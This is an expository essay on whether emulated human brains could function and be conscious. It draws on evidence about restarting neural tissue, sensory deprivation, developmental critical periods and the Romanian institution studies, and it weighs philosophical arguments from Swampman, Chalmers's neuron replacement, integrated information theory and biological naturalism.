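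These experiments count against Epstein's suggestion that a snapshot of a brain would mean nothing once the living activity had stopped. Activity in the tissue had stopped, and it resumed without anyone supplying a pattern. German's team see this as support for the view that brain function emerges from brain structure. But "structure" here includes every receptor, ion channel and enzyme in the tissue, and a scan of fixed tissue captures far less.

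### Starting values for a computed brain

Living tissue restarts easily because it still has the machinery that maintains its running state. As a cell warms up, its ion pumps push sodium out and draw potassium in, which restores the voltage across the membrane. Its enzymes make new transmitter, and its synapses refill. Nobody has to know the right ion concentrations or transmitter levels for this to happen. In an emulation, these processes happen only if the builders have modelled them, and each needs a starting value.

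Poor starting values often correct themselves. Suppose a quantity x starts at x₀ and returns to its normal value x* with a time constant τ:

x(t) = x* + (x₀ − x*) · e^(−t/τ)

After five time constants, less than 1 per cent of the initial error remains. With typical values, that gives:

| Quantity | Time constant | Time until the error is below 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane voltage | 20 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds |
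| Transmitter ready for release | 0.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Cortisol, a stress hormone, in the blood | 1.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| Synaptic scaling | 1 day | 5 days |

The builders could therefore guess the fast quantities quite badly and wait a few seconds for them to settle. They would have to be more careful with the slow ones, because a bad guess would leave the rest of the brain running under the wrong conditions for hours or days. The equation applies only if the model has the right x* and there is only one value to return to. Some networks, like the macaque model, have both a healthy and a runaway state, and their starting values determine which one they enter.

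Waiting can't bring back information that existed only in the running state. A sentence the person was in the middle of saying would be gone, and so would any memory that had not yet altered the synapses in a way the scan could detect. The copy might lose its memory of a few minutes or hours, as a person can after a concussion. The builders would need to find a healthy starting state only once, since they could save it and restart from it whenever they liked.

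### What a brain receives from its body

A restarted brain also needs to be connected to something whose signals change when the brain acts, because a brain constantly adjusts the body and responds to the results.

| Signal | What the brain uses it for | What the builders would have to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Hormones, glucose and salts in the blood | Hunger, thirst, stress and sleep | A model of blood chemistry |
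| Carbon dioxide in the blood | Setting the rate of breathing | A gas level that falls when the simulated body breathes |
| Pressure in the arteries | Adjusting the heartbeat | A pulse that responds to the brain's commands |
| Stretching of the stomach and gut | Hunger, fullness and nausea | Signals that follow simulated meals |
| Muscles, joints and inner ear | Correcting movement and keeping balance | Feedback within tens of milliseconds |

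Getting one of these wrong could be worse than leaving it out. When physiologists raised the blood carbon dioxide of completely paralysed volunteers, the volunteers still felt a desperate need for air. An emulation with too high a value for carbon dioxide might feel that it was suffocating for as long as it ran, even if its neurons were simulated perfectly.

Blood chemistry looks manageable to model. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that the body has 2,000 to 2,500 small-molecule compounds, most of which change over seconds or longer, so modeling them would be simple compared with modeling the brain. It would be much harder if the model also had to include protein interactions, which may number about 650,000.

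A scan of the brain alone would miss what the spinal cord's networks have learned, so the copy would lose some of the original's control over movement. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest attaching a standard spinal cord and letting the brain adapt to it, but this might take months of subjective time, during which the simulated body would be practically paralysed. Scanning the cord too would be better, and would add only about 13.5 million neurons.

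The roadmap distinguishes two standards for a simulated body and its surroundings. An "adequate" simulation gives the emulation enough of the right information to function and act. A "convincing" one feels completely or almost completely real. Video-game technology could provide adequate surroundings, with sight and sound but little else, which would be enough for testing. Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulated person might need a convincing world for long-term well-being, since an adequate one would probably feel confining.

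A simulated world can be convincing without being accurate in every detail. People can fail to notice a 20 per cent change in an object's length when they aren't attending to it, and a 3 per cent change when they are. Touch is more demanding and may need a thousand updates a second. Computing power isn't the main obstacle, since the roadmap's estimate for a body with about 600 soft, deforming muscles is around 10^14 operations a second, less than half a per cent of the lowest figure that Zanichelli and colleagues give for a human brain.

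The harder problem is translating signals between the body and the neurons, which Eon's team did largely by hand for their embodied fly. For a person, the software would have to translate hormones and neuropeptides as well as sights and sounds, and modellers do not yet routinely connect brain models to interactive surroundings. Adult brains can tolerate some errors in this translation. For example, people learn to use a prosthetic limb or a cochlear implant, which reduces sound to a few electrical channels.

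### Evidence from isolation and paralysis

In *A Tip For The Surivial Of Humanity* (2013), the programmer Robert O'Callahan argues that people with severe disabilities cope with losing sensation and movement "without going mad", and that emulated minds probably would too. He cites no studies, but there is evidence both for and against this.

Sandberg and Bostrom are more cautious. They cite a 1966 study by Zubek and MacNeill as evidence that sensory or motor deprivation impairs thought and perception within a few days. The best-known deprivation experiments took place at McGill University in the early 1950s, when psychologists paid students $20 a day to lie on a bed wearing translucent goggles, gloves and cardboard cuffs. The students had trouble concentrating, many hallucinated, and few lasted more than two or three days.

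Expectation may explain part of this. In 1964 Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe put volunteers in an ordinary lit room for four hours. The half who had first signed a frightening release form and learned where to find a panic button showed more of the symptoms attributed to sensory deprivation. But nobody has shown that expectation accounts for everything the McGill students experienced, and no ethical experiment could isolate people for years.

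Locked-in syndrome lasts much longer. It usually follows a brainstem stroke that paralyses almost every voluntary muscle but leaves the person conscious and often able to blink or move their eyes. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed French patients in 2011 and analysed the answers of 65, of whom 47 described themselves as happy and 18 as unhappy. Only about half of those invited replied, so unhappy patients may be under-represented, but the answers are still strong evidence that people can think clearly for years with hardly any movement. In 2022, Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues described a man with motor neurone disease who could no longer reliably control even his eyes. Using electrodes in his brain, he spelled out sentences about his care, his food and his young son.

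Other people lose sensation. At 19, Ian Waterman lost his sense of touch and of limb position below the neck. At first he couldn't control his body, but he taught himself to walk by watching his limbs and planning each movement. Missing input can also produce false perceptions in otherwise sane people. Those who lose much of their sight in later life sometimes see faces or patterns that aren't there, though most understand that the images aren't real.

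The locked-in patients could still hear, and most could see and feel. Waterman could see, and he still felt pain and temperature. All of them had a heartbeat, a blood supply, hormones and signals from the gut. The evidence supports O'Callahan if the emulation has a clumsy body, a few good senses and realistic chemistry, but we can infer very little from it about a mind with no input at all.

A rare operation for severe epilepsy comes closer to that case. Surgeons disconnect most of one hemisphere of a child's brain and leave it in place with its blood supply. In 2025, Michele Colombo and colleagues reported that in ten such children the isolated cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep while the children were awake, even months or years after surgery. This shows that a large area of cortex can't be relied on to keep up waking activity by itself. But the operation also cuts the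 fibres from the brainstem that keep the cortex awake. A whole-brain emulation would include those fibres, so the result doesn't show that a bodiless emulation would sleep for ever.

Running an emulation faster than a human brain would make its isolation worse. At five times human speed, it would experience a weekend without input as ten days, unless someone paused it.

### The embodiment objection

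Some critics think the body matters to intelligence, not just to sanity. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, Francis Heylighen argues that intelligence is rooted in a rich, continuous exchange between senses, movements and the outside world. He concludes that a closed system, like the philosopher's imaginary brain in a vat, couldn't become superhumanly intelligent. He expects superhuman intelligence to emerge instead from a "Global Brain", a network of people, computers and other technologies.

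According to the roadmap, an emulation needn't be cut off from the real world. It could control a robot, or live in a simulated world that receives information from the real one. The amount of data would be manageable, since by one estimate a human eye sends the brain about ten million bits a second, less than many home internet connections carry.

A robot body works well only if the emulation runs at close to human speed. At a thousand times that speed, a one-second movement would seem to last nearly 17 minutes. At 1/120 of human speed, the pace of the Digital Twin Brain, a one-second fall would seem to last eight milliseconds, too short for the emulation to react. A simulated body avoids the problem because it can run at the same speed as the brain.

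But a simulated world contains only what its programmers put in it or what follows from their rules. An emulated chemist could practise known techniques there, but would have to wait for real experiments to learn how an unfamiliar substance behaves. Heylighen's objection is therefore stronger against a superintelligence that develops in isolation than against an emulation that only has to stay sane and do useful work.

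*Glamour muscles* (2023) sets a stricter standard for the kind of embodiment that matters for intelligence. A system has to help maintain and reshape its own body and resist its destruction, not just have a body and move it around. The paper allows that a program that can't move through physical space might meet this standard better than a walking robot.

On that view, a simulated body would need to tire, go hungry and suffer damage as well as have realistic limbs, and the emulation's choices should affect the body's condition. An emulated adult would already have the drives that make a person eat, rest and avoid injury, provided the copy reproduced their causes. If the simulated body never needed food, the drive to eat would have nothing to regulate. Hunger that no meal could relieve would be a fault in the body model, even if the brain were a perfect copy.

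## Whether a conscious brain has to develop

As a brain develops, its cells divide, move and connect under the control of genes, and experience adjusts the connections once signals start to flow. The claim that only development can tune a brain's parts to one another covers both processes, but builders might find one much easier to replace than the other.

### How a brain develops

Human DNA is far too small to contain a list of the brain's connections. It has about 3.2 billion letters, or 6.4 billion bits at two bits per letter. Picking out one neuron from 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list naming the target of each of 100 trillion synapses would need 3.6 × 10^15 bits, over half a million times as many. Genes specify proteins, which make each cell respond to its surroundings in particular ways. A growing nerve fibre, for example, follows chemical trails and settles where the chemicals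 match the receptors at its tip. In the 1940s the neurobiologist Roger Sperry cut the optic nerves of frogs and turned their eyes upside down. The fibres grew back to their old targets, so the frogs struck downwards at flies above them, and practice never corrected the mistake.

Neurons start firing before the senses work. In the retina, for example, this early firing sweeps across neighbouring cells in waves. Connections from cells that fire together tend to grow stronger, so the waves help sharpen the map that links each part of the retina to a place in the brain.

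Young brains also make more connections than they keep. Peter Huttenlocher's counts in the 1980s showed that synapses in the human visual cortex peak about eight months after birth, then fall by about 40 per cent by the age of 11. Farisco, Evers and Changeux write in *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) that about half of the adult brain's synapses form after birth, over roughly 25 years. Changeux and two colleagues proposed in 1973 that activity selects which surplus connections survive, an idea similar to Edelman's later theory.

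Connections that share a target compete for it. In a simple model, let s be the share of a neuron's input that comes from the left eye, and let a and b be the activity of the left and right eyes. At each step:

s → s·a / (s·a + (1 − s)·b)

If each eye starts with half and the left eye is only 10 per cent less active, its share falls to 11 per cent after 20 steps. If both eyes are equally quiet, each keeps its half.

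Experience has its greatest effect during critical periods. *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development* (Nelson, Zeanah and Fox, 2019) distinguishes strictly critical periods, after which the damage from missing input is permanent, from "sensitive" ones, after which recovery is difficult but possible. They think nearly all the human examples are sensitive periods, but follow popular usage in calling both kinds critical. In the visual cortex of mice, the period opens when certain inhibitory neurons mature, and it closes as molecular brakes build up, including a mesh of sugars and proteins around those neurons. When Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved the mesh in adult rats in 2002, closing one eye shifted the cortex's responses towards the open eye, as it does in young animals.

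### What missing input does

In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eyelid of newborn kittens shut for several months. When they reopened the eye, the kittens could hardly use it. Only one of 84 cells in the visual cortex responded to it, according to *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*. *Against cortical reorganisation* reports that closing an adult cat's eye had far less effect. Kittens are most vulnerable at four to five weeks old, and the vulnerability becomes negligible somewhere between four and eight months.

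The damage came largely from competition. *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* reports that when Hubel and Wiesel kept both eyes closed from birth, more than half of the cells still responded to both. Closing both eyes therefore did less harm to these connections than closing one, as the simple model predicts. Some of the damage is reversible. *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens* reports that a brief period in total darkness helped kittens recover sharp vision in the deprived eye, though the recovery depended on the other eye.

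Some babies are born with cataracts so dense that they see no patterns until surgeons remove the cataracts, which may not happen for years in poor countries. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness* reports that after treatment they need letters about ten times the normal size, on average. How long they had been blind mattered more than how long they had been able to see since. They have lasting trouble seeing contrast, combining motion cues and using vision to guide movement, and probably telling faces apart. But they see colours and simple shapes well, and can tell faces from other objects.

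The timing of surgery seems to matter most in early infancy. *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients* reports that each extra week of visual deprivation in the first three to four months lowers later acuity. *Long-Term Visual Acuity in Young Children After Lensectomy for Congenital Cataract* found no clear effect of age at surgery, but the odds of low vision were five to six times as high in children with a cataract in one eye as in those with cataracts in both. Competition between the eyes would explain this, although the children with one cataract also had surgery later.

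Early blindness leaves physical traces too. *Altered visual cortex excitatory/inhibitory ratio following transient congenital visual deprivation in humans* found a lower ratio of excitatory to inhibitory transmitter chemicals in the visual cortex of people whose sight had been restored by surgery. *Sound suppresses earliest visual cortical processing after sight recovery* studied 14 people who had been blind for three and a half years on average. Typically more than a decade after surgery, sounds still altered the first response of their visual cortex. Experience helps set the balance between excitation and inhibition, which a network needs to stay stable. But these people's brains remained stable without normal early visual experience.

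#### The Romanian institutions

Children in Romanian institutions lacked attention, conversation and affection. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project recruited 136 of them, aged 6 to 31 months, from six institutions. The researchers trained foster families and drew names from a hat to decide which children would move in with them, as *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes. Because the choice was random, later differences between the groups are good evidence of the effects of foster care.

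At 18, the children assigned to foster care scored nine IQ points higher than the others, as Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022) report in *Foster Care Leads to Sustained Cognitive Gains Following Severe Early Deprivation*. Nelson's team also looked for the age before which a move helped most:

| What improved | Age before which foster care helped most |
|---|---|
| Repetitive movements | 12 months |
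| Speaking and understanding language | 15 months |
| Social skills at age 8, as rated by teachers | 20 months |
| Security of attachment | 24 months |
| Reading | 24 months |
| IQ at four and a half | 24 months |

These ages are approximate because the foster group had only 68 children. By age eight, IQ no longer depended on when a child had moved, though the foster group as a whole kept its advantage. Foster care did little for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or for most tests of planning and self-control. Deprivation seemed not to have affected the children's ability to recognise faces and emotions in the first place.

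A second study followed children whom British families adopted from Romanian institutions at up to 43 months old. In *Early childhood deprivation is associated with alterations in adult brain structure*, Mackes, Golm and colleagues (2020) scanned 67 of them as young adults, along with 21 people adopted within Britain. On average, the Romanian group's brains were 8.6 per cent smaller and their IQs were about 11 points lower. Each extra month of deprivation was associated with a further 0.27 per cent reduction in brain size. The study was not randomised, but birth weight, undernutrition and genetic scores for brain size did not explain the link with the length of deprivation. By adulthood, most of the wider group of Romanian adoptees had cognitive abilities in the normal range, and nearly all the severe, lasting problems were in those adopted after six months of age.

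Faulty experience can therefore do lasting but selective harm. The adoptees could talk, learn and make plans, and nobody doubts that they were conscious. This is evidence against the idea that a brain with a seriously abnormal history would fail altogether. It is weaker evidence about a brain with no history, because even the most neglected children had grown normally in many respects and had moved, heard voices and eaten meals.

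### Circuits that form without spikes

In *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity*, Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert (2024) suppressed much more neural activity than closing an eye does. They kept zebrafish in tricaine, a drug that blocks spikes, from a day and a half after fertilisation until the sixth day, while the brain was forming. They then washed out the drug and showed the fish moving stripes. A normal larva turns and swims with such stripes, a reflex that helps it hold its place in a stream.

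The fish could swim and see almost at once. They turned the correct way 55 per cent of the time in the first hour, 75 per cent after two hours and 93 per cent after a day, compared with 96 per cent for normal fish. They might have learned the skill during those hours, so the team filmed the brains of three fish as the drug wore off. As soon as the cells responded to the stripes, they responded selectively to one direction. The circuits seem to have formed correctly without any spikes, and the delay probably came from the drug.

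The fish swam at most half as often as normal fish, and some had hunched backs. Tricaine also leaves intact other signals that the team thinks are essential to building a brain, including the spontaneous release of transmitters. Following stripes is an instinct in an animal with about 100,000 neurons. Barabási and colleagues expect animals to have to learn anything that evolution couldn't anticipate, which for humans would include reading, arithmetic and any particular language.

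Still, this is strong evidence against the broadest version of the premise. Some circuits can become well tuned with no history of spikes, because growth alone sets the connections. Someone who knew the final connections of such a circuit could presumably enter them directly into a model.

### Development and consciousness

Farisco and colleagues compare AI systems with the human brain to find features that may have made human consciousness possible. Two of these are the brain's spontaneous activity and its long development after birth.

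They describe the brain as constantly generating predictions about the world and testing them, whereas computers mostly wait for input. They also cite work suggesting that people need spontaneous brain activity to become conscious of a stimulus. An emulation could have spontaneous activity without having grown up. Some neurons fire spontaneously because of the ion channels in their membranes, so a model with the right channels would do the same.

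Long development is harder to replace. Farisco and colleagues argue that years of contact with people and things leave their mark on a child's synapses, and that consciousness develops in four stages:

| Stage | Typical abilities | When humans reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal consciousness | Forming and storing representations, exploring | Around 25 to 30 weeks of gestation |
| Recursive consciousness | Holding several representations at once, telling one's own touch from another's | Around birth |
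| Self-consciousness | Recognising oneself in a mirror | End of the second year |
| Reflective consciousness | Understanding other minds, reporting one's own experience | After three to five years |

They think artificial systems might reach the first stage and perhaps show some features of the second, but they see no present way to build the last two. They rule out replicating human consciousness with current AI, though they allow that a machine might have a different kind. They also say their evidence is "not sufficient to conclude" that the brain features they list are necessary. A four-year-old has both more experience and more mature wiring than a newborn, so observing normal children doesn't show which of the two brings on reflective consciousness. An emulation might be given the wiring without the experience.

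The age at which consciousness begins limits how much development it could need. *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, 2026) reports replies from 247 people at two conferences on consciousness. Of these, 75 per cent thought newborns are conscious and 9 per cent thought they aren't. The most popular answer for when consciousness begins, chosen by 44 per cent, was after 24 weeks of gestation. About half thought self-consciousness begins after the age of six months. Only about a fifth of those registered for the conferences replied, and their opinions can't be checked because nobody has a test of consciousness for infants.

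The biological evidence is consistent with consciousness starting early but doesn't prove it. Connections between the thalamus and the cortex form around week 25 of pregnancy, according to *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness*. Hugo Lagercrantz has argued that a surge of noradrenaline wakes the brain at birth. *When does consciousness arise?* argues for a start in the third trimester instead, because fetuses already respond to stimuli before birth. However, those responses may not be conscious, since people also respond to some stimuli while asleep.

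If newborns are conscious, consciousness doesn't require childhood, language or culture. Childhood would still matter for what a person can think about, and perhaps for self-awareness. Consciousness might still require the months of growth and spontaneous neural firing before birth.

### Whether a finished brain could be made another way

The fact that brains normally develop doesn't show that they have to. Until the 1960s, all insulin came from living bodies. In 1965 chemists in China reported that they had assembled it from amino acids and that it worked when they injected it into mice. How the insulin was made didn't matter, because its effects depend on its structure.

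Insulin has only 51 amino acids, however, and Farisco and colleagues point out that nobody has yet assembled even the simplest living organism from its separate molecules. This is a good reason to expect great practical difficulty. It isn't evidence that a correctly assembled organism would fail to live. To defend the premise about development as a claim of principle, someone would have to explain why a brain with the right structure and running state would still malfunction. (A philosopher might say that a history is part of having a mind, but that is a different claim from saying that an untuned brain would break down.)

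A copy of an adult brain inherits the bad results of development as well as the good. If the original had cataracts removed late, the copy should have the same trouble with faces, which would make it faithful and no worse off than the original. But a scan might miss the molecular brakes that end critical periods. If the builders didn't add them, the copy's visual cortex might be as easy to rewire as a kitten's, and a few weeks with one faulty simulated eye could do lasting damage.

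The premise is strongest against a brain assembled from average data. Suppose builders average the synapses of people who speak English, Mandarin and Arabic. Their language areas are in roughly the same places, so the average brain would have language areas too. But the connections that link particular sounds to particular meanings differ between the groups, so the average brain would speak none of the three languages. Using only English speakers wouldn't solve the problem, because Changeux's theory predicts that different experiences can give people different connections but the same abilities. Even two people who know the same word may store it differently.

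Averages should work better for circuits that grow in much the same way in everyone, such as those for breathing or detecting motion. A carefully built average brain might therefore wake, sleep and follow a moving object with its eyes without knowing any words. Its builders could try to calculate the missing adjustments, as Schuecker's team did for the macaque cortex, but nobody knows how to specify the synapses of an English speaker. In practice, the builders would probably have to raise the model, exposing it to speech and letting it learn with its critical periods open.

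### Raising an emulated infant

The builders of an emulated infant wouldn't need to know what an adult's synapses look like, but they would have to get the rules of development right. An error in those rules could have the same effect as missing input. If the period in which vision develops closed too early, for instance, the emulation might see as poorly as a child whose cataracts were removed late, even with perfect simulated eyes.

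How long the upbringing takes depends on the emulation's speed:

| Speed relative to a human | First six months | First two years | Eighteen years | How long a one-second smile seems to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 2 years | 18 years | 1 second |
| 5 | 37 days | 146 days | 3.6 years | 5 seconds |
| 100 | 1.8 days | 7.3 days | 66 days | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 1,000 | 4.4 hours | 17.5 hours | 6.6 days | 17 minutes |

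At 100 times human speed, far above djbinder's ceiling, an emulation could grow up in about 66 days, but no human could raise it. Each of its days would last 14 minutes, and a carer who left for a night's sleep would be away for more than a month of its life. Its carers would have to be emulated adults or AI systems running at the same speed. If emulated adults already existed, there would be less need to raise an infant. Nobody knows whether an AI carer could supply what the children in Bucharest lacked. A human family could raise an emulation that ran at human speed, but that would take as long as raising any other child.

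O'Callahan thinks raising an emulated infant would be riskier than copying an adult, partly because the infant would grow up in surroundings very different from those we consider good for children. He finds it hard to predict what kind of person would result. But he also thinks copying an adult may be much harder technically. The infant could form its own connections, which supports his view provided the rules of growth turn out to be simpler than the connections they produce.

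In the Romanian studies, problems that began in the first two years were still measurable in adulthood, so an emulation's builders might discover only at a simulated age of eight that something had gone wrong at six months. They could go back to an earlier saved version. But most people in Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers's survey think newborns are conscious, and if an emulated newborn were conscious too, each failed attempt could harm a child.

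### Training instead of growing up

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing suggested programming something like a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. Developers of brain-systems simulations can do this without copying any child's brain. When they train several modules together, each one adjusts to what the others do, so training can tune parts to one another, which according to the premise only development can do. Training can also give the modules separate roles, as it did in Weidler's network.

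Training differs from childhood in several ways. Farisco and colleagues note that deep-learning systems usually need far more data than people do to perform as well. Most training changes the strengths of connections in a network the developers have already laid out, though some methods also add or remove connections. Children choose much of what they experience, and pleasure, pain and affection influence what they learn from it. Farisco and colleagues think today's systems lack that emotional stake in the world and that this may be an obstacle to consciousness. The lack is less clearly an obstacle to intelligence, since language models acquired many of their abilities by predicting text.

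Artificial networks can also have something like critical periods. In 2017 Alessandro Achille, Matteo Rovere and Stefano Soatto trained a network to classify blurred pictures, then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the network never became as accurate as one trained on sharp pictures from the start, even after many more rounds of training. When they turned the pictures upside down instead of blurring them, the network recovered fully. If developers train brain-like modules one after another, a module that gets poor signals early on may therefore never work as well as it should. Deleting that module and training a new one would be a much easier decision than restarting an emulated child.

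## Whether a copy without a past could have a mind

Childhood shapes a brain's structure, and a good enough scan could record the result. Some philosophers think a past also matters in itself. They hold that two brains could be identical in every molecule, yet only one would have thoughts, because only one has the right history.

### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the difference. Davidson argued that Swampman can't recognise his friends, because it has never met them, and that it means nothing by the sounds it makes.

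The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that she had described much the same case in 1984, but for a different reason. Davidson thought Swampman lacked a personal history, while she was more concerned that it lacked an evolutionary one. In her theory, an organ's function is whatever its ancestors did that led natural selection to preserve it, and beliefs get their meaning from brain systems with functions of this kind. Swampman's brain has no ancestors, so it has no function, and she concludes that Swampman doesn't think.

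Fred Dretske put more weight on learning. Suppose a rat learns that a tone signals food. A brain state that occurs when the tone sounds comes to send the rat to the feeder because it indicated the tone. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske held that this history is what makes the state mean that the tone is sounding. The same state in a duplicate rat with no past would also send it to the feeder, but would mean nothing. Dretske later extended the idea to experience, which he thought depended on functions the senses had acquired through evolution. On his view, Swampman would therefore feel nothing either.

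These theories are attractive because they explain how a thought can be wrong. A frog will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly. If the frog's brain state meant whatever set it off, it would mean "fly or pellet" and the frog would never be mistaken. On these theories, the state means "fly" because catching flies fed the frog's ancestors.

Many people find the conclusion about Swampman incredible. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes critics who take it as given that Swampman has meaningful thoughts and reject any theory that implies otherwise. Their intuition is weak evidence, since nobody has practice judging such cases. A better objection is that Davidson's own theory of interpretation seems to conflict with his example. He held that an interpreter can work out what speakers mean by observing what they say in which circumstances, and an interpreter could do that with Swampman.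 *Swampman, response-dependence, and meaning* (2012) argues that the example involves a conflict between two accounts of meaning, both of which tie meaning to people's responses.

Another reply is that Swampman's thoughts are about whatever it would now recognise and act on. Millikan objects that this depends on the circumstances. Swampman would recognise Davidson's wife in good light but not in a perfect disguise, and it would greet a lookalike just as warmly. To exclude disguises and lookalikes, one has to say which conditions are normal, and Millikan thinks only history can settle that. She concludes that present dispositions place no limits on what Swampman is thinking about. That seems too strong, because if Swampman asks for water, drinks it and stops asking, we can at least rule out that it was asking for molybdenum.

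Perhaps the dispute is only about whether to use the word "thinking" for what Swampman does. Millikan replies that psychologists can generalise about people because people share a history, whereas Swampman resembles the rest of us only because he resembles Davidson. This is a good reason for psychologists to exclude him from their samples, but not a reason to doubt that he could design a bridge.

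### Whether a scan gives a copy a past

A copy of an adult brain differs from Swampman because its structure is not a coincidence. If Davidson had never met a certain friend, a scan of his brain would contain no trace of that friend. The copy can recognise the friend because the friend affected Davidson's synapses through his eyes, and the scanner recorded the result. Davidson's and Dretske's theories therefore give little reason to deny that the copy's thoughts have meaning.

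Millikan's theory is a harder case, because she thinks a species consists of organisms linked by descent. She writes that dogs "must be born of other dogs, not just like other dogs", and an emulation is scanned rather than born. But she also explains the unity of a species partly by the copying of genes, and she describes a person tomorrow as a sort of copy of the person today. An emulation copies a brain that evolved, and its builders choose which features to copy because of what those features did in the original. Someone could still insist on biological descent, but would have to explain why biological copying counts and scanning doesn't.

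The other kinds of emulated brain have weaker links to a past. A brain assembled from average data owes its neural connections to real people's lives, but none of its "memories" would come from a particular event. An emulated infant would acquire its own history, but if it grew up in a simulated world, its word "tree" would presumably refer to simulated trees. Even a copy of an adult could have some memories like Swampman's. If the builders filled a gap in the scan with a guess that happened to produce a vivid memory of a real beach the original never visited, that memory would not, on a historical theory, be about the beach.

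None of this would make the copy behave differently. Neurons respond to their present state and inputs, and in Davidson's story nobody notices anything wrong. Millikan's theory implies that a brain with no history can't malfunction. She says Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests. An emulation's builders have such interests, so they can compare the emulation with a healthy brain and call a seizure a fault, whatever the emulation's history.

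Dretske's claim that experience needs a past is harder to test. In *A theory of neural emulators*, Mitelut (2024) conjectures instead that conscious states depend on patterns of neural activity and not on what caused them. As support, Mitelut notes that surgeons can make awake patients feel emotions, see images or want to act by applying a current to the brain. This shows that an experience can have an artificial trigger. But the patients' brains had evolved and learned in the usual way, so Dretske could accept this evidence.

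### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

A copy with meaningful thoughts might still have no experiences. In an excerpt from *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that it would have them. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one by one with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals did. The person's behaviour never changes, and at every stage they say they are conscious. He considers what could happen to their experience:

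- **It could vanish suddenly.** One replacement would then make the difference between full experience and none. If the surgeons divided that replacement into ten smaller ones, one of those would have to make the difference, and so on down to a part too tiny for this to be believable.
- **It could fade.** Halfway through, the person might see only in black and white, yet describe a sunset as fluently as ever and believe that nothing had changed.
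- **It could last to the end.** Chalmers thinks this is by far the most plausible outcome.

He infers that experience depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. This is true of some properties, such as being a computer, so a simulated computer is a computer. Wetness also depends on the material, so a simulated rainstorm isn't wet.

Chalmers's argument concerns only what a working emulation would feel. It assumes that perfect replacements are possible, so it can't show that an emulation would work.

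The neuroscientist Anil Seth collects several objections in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Ned Block thinks the argument begs the question, because if experience depends on biological material, replacing that material will change the experience. The person needn't notice, because someone's experience can change without their being aware of it. People with Anton's syndrome offer some support for this, since they insist that they can see despite having lost their sight through brain damage. However, they bump into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient would behave normally.

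Seth's main objection is that nobody could make the silicon replacements for neurons. He repeated it in January 2026 in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, citing research by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels that suggests some neurons fire to clear waste from their own metabolism. A perfect silicon substitute would then need a metabolism too. Another example, from the philosopher Rosa Cao, is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes through cell membranes. A substitute would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

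This is a strong objection to putting silicon neurons into a living brain, but a weaker one to emulating the whole brain in software, where metabolism and nitric oxide are additional quantities to calculate. The amount of computation depends on the detail required. Dividing a 1.4-litre brain into cubes 10 micrometres wide gives about 1.4 trillion places to track nitric oxide, far fewer than the brain's synapses. Cubes 1 micrometre wide would give 1,400 trillion, more than the highest estimate for synapses.

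An emulation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as its errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Chalmers could restate his argument with slightly imperfect replacement parts, but it would be less secure, because a critic could say that the small differences matter for experience.

### Integrated information theory

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causal structure of the hardware. Roughly, a system is conscious if its parts affect one another so thoroughly that dividing it would destroy some of its power to influence its own future and past states. On this theory, an experience is the structure of causes and effects in whatever physical system is most integrated in this way. Seth explains that a network with the right physical loops would therefore have some consciousness, whatever it is made of, but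 one whose signals flow only forwards would have none.

An emulation's software would contain the brain's loops, but it would run on ordinary chips, which move numbers between memory and processors and have physical connections nothing like a brain's. In 2024 Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues applied the theory to a simple computer that exactly simulated a small network, and found that the computer didn't have the network's causal structure. They concluded that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, perhaps even neuron by neuron, without having the person's experiences.

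On this theory, the same emulation might be conscious on chips physically wired like a brain but not in an ordinary data centre. Chalmers allows his surgeons either to replace neurons with silicon circuits or to move the neurons' processing to a computer linked to the brain by radio. Under the theory, the circuits might preserve consciousness, but moving the processing to an ordinary computer would end it, even though the person went on talking as before. The theory's supporters have to accept this outcome, which Chalmers finds incredible.

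Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a more general problem in 2019. Suppose a looped network changes its state x by a rule f at each step. After three steps its state is:

x₃ = f(f(f(x₀)))

An engineer could get the same result without loops by putting three copies of f in a row. For any fixed number of steps, a long enough chain gives the same outputs as the looped network. According to the theory, only the looped version is conscious, but because the outputs match, no behavioural test could confirm the difference, even one that uses the system's reports about itself. Doerig's team concluded that theories of this kind are either false or impossible to test scientifically. Supporters can answer that they test the theory on human brains, where they have good reason to trust people's reports, but that leaves its predictions about computers without any direct check. Both sides accept that two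 systems can behave identically when only one has loops, so the theory gives no reason to expect an unconscious emulation to malfunction.

### Biological naturalism

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He starts from the theory that a brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its errors. Many of these predictions concern the body's internal condition and help keep the body alive. Seth traces the same process down to single cells, which constantly rebuild themselves, and suspects that experience depends on this living material. A computer running an emulation could simulate cells rebuilding themselves but would not rebuild itself.

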